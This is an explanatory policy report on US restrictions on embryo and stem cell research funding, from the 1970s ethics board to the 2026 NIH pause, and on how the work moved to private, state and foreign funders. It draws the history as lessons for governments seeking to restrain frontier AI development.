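# Funding Restrictions on Research: What US Embryo and Stem Cell Limits Show About Controlling Frontier AI

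## What is a funding restriction on research, and how can work escape it?

A funding restriction on research is a rule that withholds money from an activity, or attaches conditions to the money, without making the activity illegal. A prohibition makes the activity illegal no matter who pays for it. Food benefits in the United States show the difference. *What Can SNAP Buy?*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture, lists beer, wine and cigarettes among the things a household cannot buy with its benefits. An adult in that household can still buy all three with wages. If the household was already going to spend some of its wages on groceries, it can use the benefits for the groceries and those wages for the beer, so the rule doesn't change what it buys. A household with no other cash cannot buy the beer.

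US policy on human embryo research has changed little in half a century. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) traces the refusal of federal money back to 1973 and notes that it never extended to privately funded work. Two later rules did the most to shape the field. Since 1996, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and in 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for stem cell research to cells that laboratories already had. Some of the work stopped, some was delayed, and some found other funders. This history is relevant to how a government might restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Governments give research grants to AI scientists, buy AI products, license chip exports and can limit data centres or investment.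 Using any of these powers to restrict AI might slow the work, or might only move it elsewhere.

### Embryos, stem cells and derivation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is an infertility treatment in which a clinic fertilises eggs in the laboratory and places a resulting embryo in the womb. An embryo is the organism in its first weeks after fertilisation. IVF generally produces more embryos than a patient needs, and clinics often freeze the rest. A couple may discard the spare embryos, donate them to research or let another couple adopt them, according to *Stem Cell Research* (2013), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

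Stem cell researchers want embryos about five days old. An embryo at that stage is about the size of the dot on a printed "i" (A Closer Look at Stem Cells, *Embryonic Stem Cells*). It contains a clump of 30 to 34 unspecialised cells that would form the fetus in a pregnancy (National Academies, *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, 2005). Researchers can remove these cells and grow them in a dish as human embryonic stem cells (hESCs), which can develop into any tissue of the body.

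Derivation means making a new stem cell line from an embryo, and it destroys the embryo. The researcher moves the embryo's inner cells into a dish of nutrient broth, where they often fail to grow. If they survive and multiply until they crowd the dish, the researcher transfers them to fresh dishes and repeats this for many months. The result is a stem cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing without specialising. *Stem Cell Basics*, a primer from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that laboratories can freeze batches of a line and ship them to colleagues. One derivation can therefore supply many laboratories, and a scientist can work with hESCs for years without touching an embryo. Much of the American dispute over funding has been about whether paying for that later work amounts to paying for the derivation.

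### What training a frontier model requires

In training, an AI model learns patterns from data. Developers give the model a vast number of examples, and software adjusts its internal settings whenever the model makes a mistake. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 simple calculations, which would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one calculation per person per second.

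Developers finish the training calculations in weeks or months by spreading them over tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The usual word for this processing power is compute. The chips sit in data centres, which *AI data centers*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes as warehouses that consume as much power as small cities. Training also requires data, and a large language model trains on a significant share of all the text on the internet. Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run.

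Developers also need staff, and capital to pay for everything. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the best-known attempt to break down the cost, found that computing hardware made up 47–64% of development cost for the models it examined in depth, research staff 29–49% (including their shares in the company) and energy 2–6%. Spending has grown enormously since, so the proportions may have shifted. An input that makes up a small share of the cost can still be essential. Electricity costs much less than chips, but a data centre can't train a model without a power connection.

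### What a rule can attach to

A rule meant to limit research can restrict how particular funds are spent, set conditions on whoever receives them, restrict an input to the research, or require approval for the work. The choice matters because researchers can avoid each kind of rule in a different way.

A condition on the dollar covers only what a particular grant or contract pays for. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is a very clear example. Its text, reproduced in Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, begins "None of the funds made available in this Act" and then lists forbidden uses of those funds. It doesn't cover what a laboratory does with other money, so work can escape this kind of condition when another funder pays. That can still be expensive. Scientists who used private money for stem cell lines that were ineligible under the 2001 policy had to keep that work separate from their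 federal projects, and the Congressional Research Service reports that this often meant building a duplicate laboratory.

A condition on the recipient reaches further, covering everything an organisation does if it takes any of the money. A 2003 US law on AIDS funding contained both sorts of condition, which Chief Justice Roberts (2013) described in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. One barred groups from spending the grant money on promoting prostitution. The other denied the money to groups that had no policy opposing prostitution, and so governed what a group stood for even in work that the government did not fund. The Supreme Court struck down the second condition because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) explains, the First Amendment does not let the government control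 speech outside the programme it is paying for. The ruling concerned speech, so it leaves open whether a government could require a university to give up some kind of experiment altogether in return for its grants. Work escapes a condition on the recipient when the organisation turns the money down, or when a separate organisation that takes none of it does the work.

With a control on an input, the rule falls on something the work cannot do without, such as a cell line or an advanced chip. Rich and poor laboratories then face the same obstacle, and finding a new funder does not remove it. Work escapes through stockpiles, substitutes, smuggling or a supplier whom the rule does not cover. How easily depends on the input. A laboratory that has one vial of a stem cell line can grow more of it, while nobody can grow a chip from another chip. (The 2001 stem cell policy looks like a control on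 an input, since it sorted cell lines by date. But it restricted only people who were spending federal money, so it was really a condition on the dollar.)

A required approval is a permission that everyone must obtain before taking some step, whoever pays. In Britain, for example, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act requires a licence to create an embryo, and also to keep or use one, apart from narrow exceptions connected with treatment. No licence can permit research on an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the first trace of a body axis, which the Act takes to happen within 14 days. These rules apply equally to scientists with private donors and those with government grants. Researchers can escape a required approval by leaving the jurisdiction or breaking the law.

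### Work can stop, wait, move or change form

A restriction binds when it changes how much of the targeted work people do, when they do it, or how they do it. A rule does not bind if nobody was planning to do what it forbids, or if every laboratory can get around it without extra expense or effort.

When a restriction does bind, it can stop the work, delay it, or move it. Work stops when a project loses its grant, no other funder wants it, and nobody elsewhere takes up the question. It is delayed when, for example, a scientist spends two years raising money and fitting out a second laboratory before running an experiment that was already ready. It moves when it continues under another funder or in another place. Leakage is targeted work that moves in this way because of the restriction.

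The remaining way to escape a restriction is to change the form of the work. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University reported that adding four genes made mouse skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells, and by late 2007 his group and another in Wisconsin had done the same with human cells. Yamanaka was working in Japan, so American funding rules may not have prompted the discovery. A laboratory that switches to these reprogrammed cells can still pursue much of its scientific aim without using embryos. An AI developer short of chips has a comparable option in distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls distillation a cheap way to gain capability, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

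In practice these outcomes overlap. A project might lose a year, then resume in Singapore with a different cell line. The distinctions still matter because people want restrictions for different reasons. Someone who objects to destroying embryos gains a lot if researchers switch to skin cells, but nothing if they continue the same work in another country. Someone who mainly wants time to prepare for a technology may be satisfied with a delay.

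### The leakage rate

Counting the work that moves takes a formula, and climate policy already has one. When some countries cut their carbon emissions, factories may relocate to countries that do not. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for research:

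leakage rate = work gained elsewhere because of the restriction ÷ work lost where the restriction applies

Suppose a rule removes 40 projects at home and causes 30 to appear elsewhere. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and the world loses 10 projects. The rate is 0 if none of the work moves and 1 if all of it does. In general, the world's loss is the loss at home multiplied by one minus the leakage rate.

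The rate can go above 1. If a rival government sees the rule at home as an opening, and 50 projects start abroad in place of the 40, the rate is 1.25 and the world ends up with 10 more projects than it would have had without the rule. Climate economists have taken this possibility seriously, and one model that the IPCC cites produced rates between 25% and 130%, depending on its assumptions. The panel adds that other studies point to real-world conditions that make such results unlikely.

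The two numbers in this ratio are hard to find. Counting the projects that started elsewhere because of the restriction requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. If foreign laboratories start 50 projects after the rule but would have started 20 of them anyway, only 30 count as leakage. The date of the count matters too. If 10 of the 30 displaced projects are running after one year and all 30 after three, the rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so an early measurement makes the rule look far more effective than it was. The rate also depends on what counts as "elsewhere". For a condition on federal dollars, it can be a privately funded laboratory in the same building, in which case leakage may be high while the country as a whole loses no research. Finally, counting projects gives a hurried replacement the same weight as the original.

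### Why stem cells are a useful case for AI

The 2001 policy surprised the press and many scientists. Researchers had little chance to rearrange their work beforehand, so changes that followed the announcement are easier to attribute to it. The field was also moving fast, and human embryonic stem cells had first been isolated only in 1998. Other funders were willing to step in, and the policy allowed them to. Furman and colleagues argue that scientists are most likely to work around a funding rule when the subject is "hot", when other money may be available and when they largely disagree with the reasons for the rule. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. AI researchers are more divided about the reasons for restrictions than stem cell scientists were, and some would welcome restraint.

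Published studies have also measured the restriction's effects, which is unusual for a restriction of this sort. Furman and colleagues found an early shortfall in American hESC research that shrank over the following years. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on the national total, but a shift of activity towards certain states and towards countries with more permissive rules. The studies differ on how much the country lost, but both found that American scientists turned to partners abroad.

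Frontier AI differs from stem cell research in who pays for it. Furman and colleagues roughly estimate that private funding for hESC research about matched public funding in the years after 2001, so the government was still one of the field's main funders. Most of the money in frontier AI is private, and the sums are far larger. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year. Companies also do not need to have the cash in hand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion in loans from investment funds and other institutions to finance chips and data centres for one developer, Anthropic.

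A stem cell scientist who lost federal support in 2001 had to look for another funder. A frontier AI company already has other funders, so it would lose much less if federal research money came with restrictions. A control on chips or a required approval for a data centre would apply to the company regardless of who funded it.

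## What did the US rules on embryo and stem cell money forbid?

The federal rules on human embryo research limit what federal money may pay for. The US government has never outlawed the research itself, though a few states, including South Dakota, have. The federal rules come from a 1970s regulation, a paragraph that Congress has put in a spending law every year since 1996, a lawyer's memo, and the decisions of successive presidents.

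### The Ethics Advisory Board

After the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, many people worried that scientists would experiment on fetuses that women planned to abort. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act set up a national commission on research involving fetuses and restricted federal funding for that research, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a law firm's guide to the most recent rules. In 1975 the federal health department added its own regulations, one sentence of which barred the department from funding any proposal involving human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal and advised whether it was ethically acceptable.

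The department did not convene a board until 1978. By then Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, had been waiting about a year for a decision. He wanted to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory and examine them for genetic abnormalities, to learn whether IVF was likely to be safe for the children it produced. Scientific reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had already approved the project. The question became more pressing in July 1978, when a woman in England gave birth to the first IVF baby.

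The board reported in May 1979 and found IVF research ethically acceptable, even where nobody intended to place the embryo in a womb. It attached conditions. Donors had to give informed consent, the work had to seek important knowledge that scientists could not reasonably get another way, and no embryo could stay alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. (British law later adopted the same limit.)

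Joseph Califano, the secretary who had convened the board, left office that summer without acting on its report. His successor let the board lapse in 1980. The regulation stayed in force, so every proposal involving human IVF still needed review by a board that no longer had members. Soupart died in 1981 without receiving his grant. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations never appointed new members to the board.

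All federal funding for the field was therefore blocked for 13 years, though Congress had never voted to block it and the only official ethics review had supported it. A president could maintain the block simply by leaving the ethics board's seats empty. Only scientists seeking the department's money needed approval. Private clinics could proceed without it, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981. Clinics funded their research largely from patients' fees.

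### From the 1994 panel to the rider

Congress abolished the review requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993. NIH could now fund embryo research like any other research, but it wanted guidelines first. It asked the Human Embryo Research Panel, a group of 19 scientists, lawyers, ethicists and others, to propose some. In September 1994 the panel reported its support for federal funding of studies on spare IVF embryos, generally up to 14 days of development.

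The panel also supported creating embryos for research in a few circumstances, which caused most of the controversy. Some experiments cannot use spare embryos. For example, testing whether eggs still work after freezing requires fertilising some of them, which creates embryos. On 2 December 1994, within hours of an NIH advisory committee endorsing the report, President Clinton told NIH not to fund the creation of embryos for research. He left NIH free to fund work on spare embryos.

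NIH never reached that stage. Republicans had won control of Congress the month before, and two of their House members, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, wrote an amendment to the bill that funds NIH. Clinton signed it in January 1996 as part of a spending package.

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill. It expires with the money it governs, so Congress has to pass it again each year, and it always has. NIH's *Notice of Legislative Mandates in Effect for FY 2026* (2026) records that the fiscal 2026 version is in a law signed on 3 February 2026. That fiscal year ended on 30 September. Before then, Wilson (2026) reports in *Congress Blocks White House Research Regulations*, Congress passed a stopgap to fund the government until 11 December 2026. Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider should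 still apply.

### What the rider's two clauses cover

One clause bars using funds to create human embryos "for research purposes". Whether it applies depends on why the embryo was made, so a clinic that fertilises eggs for a patient is not creating embryos for research, even if the patient later donates the spare ones to a laboratory. The clause turned Clinton's instruction into law, so that a later president could not simply reverse it.

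The other clause bars funds for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded, or knowingly exposed to too much risk. It applies regardless of the embryo's origin, so a scientist cannot use the money to take apart a spare embryo that the clinic would otherwise have thrown away.

The clause uses the federal standard for research on a fetus in the womb to define too much risk. Under that standard, a study can pose more than a minimal risk only if it might directly benefit the fetus or the pregnant woman. Any other study must also seek important knowledge that scientists cannot get any other way. The clause also cites a law that requires researchers to treat a fetus that a woman intends to abort as carefully as one she intends to carry to term. By the same logic, a scientist cannot defend a risky experiment on an embryo by pointing out that it was never going to develop.

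NIH enforced the rider. About a year after it passed, the public learned that the agency had cut ties with Mark Hughes, a geneticist at Georgetown University. NIH had concluded that he was using federally funded staff and equipment to test the DNA of IVF embryos. The tests were meant to help couples avoid passing on serious genetic diseases, and Hughes could legally do them with private money.

The rider's definition of an embryo covers any organism made from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells, whether by fertilisation, cloning, parthenogenesis (in which an egg starts developing without sperm) or "any other means". A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the rider by making embryos in a new way. But the definition covers only organisms, a limit that soon became important.

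The rider's reach is narrower than its fame suggests. It governs the money in one annual bill, which funds the departments of health, labour and education. NIH gets its budget from that bill, so the rider covers most federal biomedical research, but other agencies get their budgets from other bills. The rider sets no penalty for private research and requires no licence. (A separate rider stops the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing proposals to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo.)

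### The Rabb opinion

In November 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had isolated human embryonic stem cells. Thomson had used private money, much of it from the company Geron, and had kept the work in a laboratory separate from his federally funded projects. The rider kept NIH from paying to derive the cells, but colleagues who received them could do their research without using embryos. Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, asked the health department's lawyers whether the agency could fund that research.

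Harriet Rabb, the department's general counsel, answered in January 1999 that it could. The rider defined an embryo as an organism, she argued, and a stem cell is not an organism because it could not develop into a human being even if a doctor placed it in a womb. In her view, experimenting on stem cells was therefore not research in which an embryo is destroyed. Federal money still could not pay for deriving the cells, because derivation does destroy an embryo.

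About 70 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the health secretary to object. They argued that nobody can study embryonic stem cells unless somebody first destroys an embryo, so the destruction is part of the research. They also thought Congress had meant to keep taxpayers from funding any of it. On this view, it would make little sense to forbid a scientist to derive a stem cell line with federal money and then pay the same scientist to work on it.

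The rider's wording can support either side, because "research in which" embryos are destroyed could mean a single project or a whole line of work that depends on the destruction. Rabb's reading gives NIH a workable test, since it can check whether a particular grant pays for destroying an embryo. The objectors' reading fits better with what many of the rider's supporters probably wanted, although nobody had isolated these cells when Congress first passed the rider. Congress has kept the relevant words in every later version, knowing how the department read them.

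Rabb's answer let the president and NIH decide which existing lines federal grantees could use. If she had answered the other way, no president could have funded any research on human embryonic stem cells without an act of Congress. Almost every federal decision on these cells since then has been about which lines qualify, and deriving new lines has remained ineligible for federal money throughout.

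The Clinton administration drew up the first funding terms. NIH guidelines of August 2000 would have let grantees study stem cell lines that others had derived from frozen spare embryos, if the donors had consented and received no payment. The guidelines set no cut-off date for deriving lines, so privately funded laboratories could have kept adding new ones. NIH invited applications, but the George W. Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, put the process on hold before the agency had awarded a grant.

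### The policy of 9 August 2001

Bush announced his own terms in a televised address on the evening of 9 August 2001. Federal money could support research on a stem cell line only if scientists had begun deriving it before 9 p.m. Eastern time that day. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and its donors had to have given informed consent and received no payment. Bush reasoned that the embryos behind these lines had already been destroyed, so funding research on the cells would not encourage anyone to destroy more.

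The policy covered anybody spending federal money on research with human embryonic stem cells, whether at a university, a hospital or the government's own laboratories. They could not use that money for any work on a line created after the cut-off date, however harmless the experiment. The cut-off did not apply to private or state money, so a company could still derive as many new lines as it wanted, and several states later set up programmes to pay for such work.

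Bush said that more than 60 eligible lines existed. The public registry that NIH opened that autumn listed 72, a dozen more than the agency's first estimate, as Clinica's *NIH (National Institutes of Health) stem cell registry underway* reported. A line could qualify once someone had started to derive it, so the registry included batches of cells that nobody had yet grown into a stable line, and some never became one.

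In October 2004, a table on NIH's website listed five eligible lines at Wisconsin, all available, and four at the Technion in Israel, three of them available. It listed seven at Reliance Life Sciences in Mumbai but gave no number for those available. Six lines from one provider were unavailable because the cells had failed to grow properly. In January 2009 NIH still kept a separate page, *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines Not Currently Available for Shipping*, for providers that had nothing to send. In the end scientists could order only about 21 lines. Laboratories had grown these in contact with mouse cells, which raised doubts about ever using them in patients.

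The 2001 policy made no research illegal, though people often remember it as a ban on stem cell research. It also opened the first federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. NIH spent about $10 million on this research in fiscal 2002 and about $88 million in fiscal 2008.

The critics still had a point, because they were comparing the policy with the August 2000 guidelines, which would have let the supply of lines keep growing. Bush's policy instead cut off federal funding for research on every line derived after his speech, including lines grown with better methods or carrying the mutations behind particular diseases. Congress passed bills in 2006 and 2007 to open funding to newer lines from spare embryos, but Bush vetoed both.

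### The 2009 order

President Obama revoked the 2001 policy on 9 March 2009. His executive order allowed NIH to fund research on human embryonic stem cells as far as the law permitted. The rider remained law, so NIH still could not pay to derive the cells from embryos.

NIH then wrote guidelines that replaced the cut-off date with a review of each line's origins. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have agreed in writing without payment. Since 7 July 2009, federally supported scientists have been able to use only lines that NIH has reviewed and accepted, according to NIH's *Request for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Line*, the form laboratories use to submit a line. Either NIH staff or a working group reviews the documents, depending on the case.

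The agency approved the first lines in December 2009. The lines on Bush's list did not carry over automatically, so their owners also had to submit them. The new registry had 200 lines by February 2013, and NIH (2026) put the total at 503 in January 2026, including more than 200 with mutations linked to disease.

The guidelines were stricter than the rider required. They excluded lines from cloned embryos and from embryos made for research. On Rabb's reading, NIH could legally have paid scientists to use those lines, as long as it did not pay for making them. Scientists could still use the excluded lines with other money.

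### *Sherley v. Sebelius*

Opponents of the new guidelines took the objection to Rabb's opinion to court in August 2009, when they sued Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary. The case came to depend on two of them, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked with adult stem cells, which researchers can obtain without destroying embryos. They argued that the guidelines violated the rider and harmed them by increasing competition for NIH grants. In June 2010, a federal appeals court agreed that this competition gave them the right to sue.

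On 23 August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to stop funding research on human embryonic stem cells while the case went on. He thought the rider clearly covered this work as research in which an embryo is destroyed, because the work depends on destroying one, no matter who does it or when. His reasoning applied equally to the lines that Bush had approved, so the order went further than the 2001 policy. NIH told its own scientists to shut down their experiments and froze new grants and renewals, but university laboratories could keep spending money they had already received.

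The order lasted 17 days before the appeals court suspended it. In April 2011 that court overturned it by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that the rider is in the present tense. It bars research in which embryos "are destroyed", which most naturally describes what happens during the government-funded project, not years earlier in another laboratory. The majority still found the rider ambiguous, and accepted NIH's reading because it was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the majority was twisting plain words.

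Lamberth then ruled for the government, the appeals court agreed in August 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. Funding for research on existing lines has been legally secure since then, though perhaps less so than it looks. The 2011 ruling followed a doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. It said that earlier rulings based on the doctrine still stand, but a court considering the rider for the first time today would have to interpret it independently. The ruling also permits NIH to fund this research but doesn't require it to.

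### The NIH notices of January 2026

The second Trump administration began with fetal tissue, which comes from a later stage of development than the embryos used for stem cells. Fetal tissue research has its own rules, which have changed with the party in the White House. Reagan's administration stopped paying for experiments that transplanted tissue from induced abortions, and Clinton lifted the restriction in 1993. In 2019 the first Trump administration ended fetal tissue research in the government's own laboratories and sent outside proposals to an ethics board. Ropes & Gray notes that in 2020 the board recommended withholding money from 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed. The Biden administration reversed the policy in 2021.

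On 22 January 2026 NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions, both in its own laboratories and in others it supports. Scientists can still use its money for research on tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, although some told *Nature* that such tissue is often unsuitable. Scientists with existing grants may move the money to other work within the same project. The change affected a small field. NIH (2026) said the number of projects had fallen steadily since 2019, to 77 in fiscal 2024.

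HHS (2026), the health department to which NIH belongs, applied the rule to all its grants and contracts the next day. The Department of War adopted a version on 20 October 2026, according to Ertelt (2026), *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*, an article from an anti-abortion news site that quotes the department's memo. The memo bars the department from funding such research and also bars the tissue from any research the department supports. On its face, the second ban would stop a scientist from using tissue bought with a private donation in a project that the department partly funds. The rule expires in October 2028 unless the department renews it.

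On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry and asked the public whether newer methods could replace the cells. Its main candidates were adult stem cells and induced pluripotent stem cells, the kind of reprogrammed cells Yamanaka made. Federally funded scientists could still use the 503 approved lines.

The pause had little immediate effect on laboratories. NIH had not approved a new line since December 2023, and it reported that submissions were declining. It also said that its support for embryonic stem cell research had been roughly flat since 2019, while support for research on reprogrammed cells was growing. The pause matters more to a laboratory that later derives a line with an unusual mutation, because federally funded colleagues cannot use it. Like Bush's policy, the pause closed the list on a particular day, but scientists now have far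 more lines to choose from.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., made officials' preference clear in the press release from NIH (2026), where he spoke of moving beyond practices that were becoming obsolete. The International Society for Stem Cell Research disagreed, calling embryonic stem cells a "gold standard", the benchmark for a cell's ability to renew itself and become other kinds of cell (ISSCR, 2026). Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* that a federation of American biology societies asked NIH to lift the pause. In *Public Comment*, however, Louttit (2026) welcomed the review on behalf of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group.

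Stopping federal research on the existing lines would not bring back the embryos they came from, and federal money already cannot pay for deriving new lines. Ending that research could save embryos only indirectly, if private laboratories derived fewer lines because fewer scientists could use them. Opponents also don't want taxpayers to take part in research they consider wrong, regardless of how many embryos ending it would save.

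Comments closed on 24 April 2026. NIH still had the notice of the pause on its registry page in early June, and it does not appear to have announced a decision since. A further restriction would not need a vote in Congress, because the 2009 order permits but does not require NIH to fund this research, and the agency's own guidelines determine which lines qualify.

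## Where did the work go, and who oversaw it there?

The federal rules left researchers free to look for money elsewhere. In most states, fertility patients, companies and donors could pay for embryo research. State governments could set up their own funds, and scientists could move to countries whose governments would pay. All of this happened to some degree. But the new funders had their own aims, so the work they supported often differed somewhat from the work that had lost federal support.

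### Fertility clinics after 1980

Howard and Georgeanna Jones opened the first American IVF clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1980, the year the Ethics Advisory Board lapsed. By the mid-1990s the country had about 300 clinics. IVF research "blossomed in the private sector" after the federal government withdrew, according to Boonstra's *Human Embryo and Fetal Research*, a review for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights.

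Because patients' fees paid for the research, clinics favoured work that might help the next patient get pregnant. A clinic that found a better way to grow embryos could attract more customers. It had much less reason to pay for a study like Soupart's, which would have brought in no business and might have frightened people away if it had found genetic abnormalities.

Some of the period's main advances came from Europe. In 1990 Alan Handyside's group in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos that doctors had tested for genetic disease before placing them in the womb. Mark Hughes, the geneticist whom NIH later dropped for testing embryos, worked with the London group on a test for cystic fibrosis. In 1992 researchers in Brussels reported the first pregnancies from injecting a single sperm into an egg, now a standard treatment for male infertility. Nobody can know whether American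 laboratories would have made these advances first with NIH grants.

Private money also paid for experiments that no administration has been willing to fund. In July 2001 the Norfolk clinic announced that it had created embryos solely to derive stem cells from them. It had paid 12 women for their eggs and produced three stem cell lines. Even the Clinton guidelines, which were looser than the policy Bush announced a month later, would have barred federal grantees from using those lines.

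### Geron and the first stem cell lines

Geron, a small Californian biotechnology company, paid for much of the work that first isolated human embryonic stem cells. It supported James Thomson in Wisconsin, John Gearhart at Johns Hopkins University and Roger Pedersen at the University of California, San Francisco. Thomson's group began with 36 donated embryos, removed the inner cells from 14 and obtained five stem cell lines. Some of the embryos came from a clinic in Haifa, Israel.

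In return, Geron got exclusive commercial rights to develop six types of tissue from the cells. The rights came from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which manages the university's patents and owned the patent on the cells. Geron then sought rights to more types, and the foundation sued in August 2001, a few days after Bush's speech. They settled in January 2002, and Geron kept exclusive rights to nerve, heart and pancreatic cells. Academic scientists could buy the original lines from the foundation's subsidiary, WiCell, for $5,000. A scientist with a federal grant to study the cells therefore still had to accept the patent holder's terms to obtain them.

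In October 2010, Geron began the first clinical trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, in patients with spinal cord injuries. It ended the programme in November 2011 to save money for its cancer drugs, months after California had agreed to lend it $25 million for the trial. The cells had raised no safety concerns. Geron had paid for a few laboratories in the 1990s, but it could not or would not pay for the much more expensive work of turning the results into a treatment.

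### Harvard and its donors

Universities with wealthy supporters could replace federal money without giving up commercial rights. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, derived 17 new stem cell lines from embryos provided by a Boston fertility clinic and reported them in March 2004. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, both private charities, helped pay for the work. Melton gave the cells to other researchers for little more than the cost of shipping. Recipients could not use federal grants to study them because the lines were derived after the 2001 cut-off.

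Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute that same year, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. By comparison, NIH spent about $38 million on human embryonic stem cell research nationwide in fiscal 2006. Although the Harvard money had to last several years and also paid for work on other kinds of stem cell, one university had raised a sum on the scale of the federal programme.

Donations probably did more to sustain the leading groups than the field as a whole. In New York, the Starr Foundation pledged $50 million in 2005 to three neighbouring institutions that were already among the richest in American medicine. A good scientist at an ordinary state university had less chance of finding such a donor, and also had to raise money for a separate laboratory.

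Money did not solve every problem at Harvard either. In 2006, after more than two years of review, its scientists received permission to try deriving stem cells from cloned embryos. They needed fresh human eggs, but the ethical guidelines they followed barred them from paying women for eggs, and hardly anyone volunteered.

### Proposition 71 and the other states

California's voters approved Proposition 71 in November 2004, with 59% in favour. It authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years and created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to award the grants. *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005) put the total cost at about $6 billion, including 30 years of interest. The measure gave priority to research that federal agencies would not fund, and the money could pay for deriving new stem cell lines, including from cloned embryos.

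California planned to spend an average of $300 million a year, whereas NIH had spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal 2004. Without the federal restriction there would probably have been no Proposition 71, so the restriction could in principle have led to much more funding than it removed. But much of the money went to other things. In 2008 CIRM awarded $271 million for buildings, and over time it turned increasingly to clinical trials and to treatments that used no embryonic cells.

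The money also arrived late. Opponents sued, and California could not sell its bonds while the cases continued. The institute survived on loans from philanthropists and then on $150 million that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger lent it from the state budget after Bush's 2006 veto. It approved its first research grants in February 2007, more than two years after the vote. The lawsuits ended that May.

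Other states had begun to act before California, or hurried to keep up with it. Daniel Perry, who led a coalition of patient groups and universities, told Russo that state politicians had stopped arguing mainly about the moral status of embryos: "Now the debate is all about economic development." More than 30 states were considering legislation by mid-2005, some of it to restrict the research. Seven states made the main commitments:

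| State | Commitment | First grants | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | $150 million for a stem cell institute, plus small research grants | December 2005 | Voters rejected a $450 million bond in 2007, and the state shelved the institute's building |
| Illinois | $10 million from the public health budget (2005) | April 2006 | A further $5 million followed, but a $1 billion plan failed |
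| Connecticut | $100 million over ten years (2005) | November 2006 | The state widened it into a regenerative medicine fund in 2014 |
| California | $3 billion over ten years (2004) | April 2006 for training, February 2007 for research | Voters added $5.5 billion in 2020 |
| Maryland | $15 million for the first year (2006) | 2007 | The fund was still making awards in the 2020s |
| New York | $600 million over 11 years (2007) | January 2008 | The state ended the programme in its 2021 budget |
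| Massachusetts | Legal protection (2005), then $1 billion for all life sciences (2008) | No separate stem cell fund | The state-funded cell bank closed in 2012 |

New Jersey awarded its first research grants more than four years after Bush's speech, dividing about $5 million among 17 projects. Laboratories elsewhere waited longer. By the time California was spending on a large scale, scientists could turn skin cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells, and Obama was about to remove the 2001 cut-off.

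Some of the plans never got through a legislature. The Illinois proposal for $1 billion depended on a tax on cosmetic surgery. The state's governor took the first $10 million from the existing health budget and set up the programme by executive order, without a separate vote on stem cells. Maryland's first bill failed narrowly in 2005, and Gearhart told Russo that Californian universities were already trying to recruit people from Johns Hopkins. The state passed a bill a year later, partly to keep them.

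This competition moved scientists around without necessarily adding to their number. Carl Gulbrandsen, the director of WiCell, expected the richer states to push up salaries, making it more expensive for Wisconsin to keep its staff. William Brody, the president of Johns Hopkins, doubted that smaller states could judge grant applications as rigorously as NIH. California tried to address this by using scientific reviewers from outside the state. But the 29-member board that ran the programme included representatives of universities that wanted its grants. A 2012 Institute of Medicine review recommended reducing that conflict of interest.

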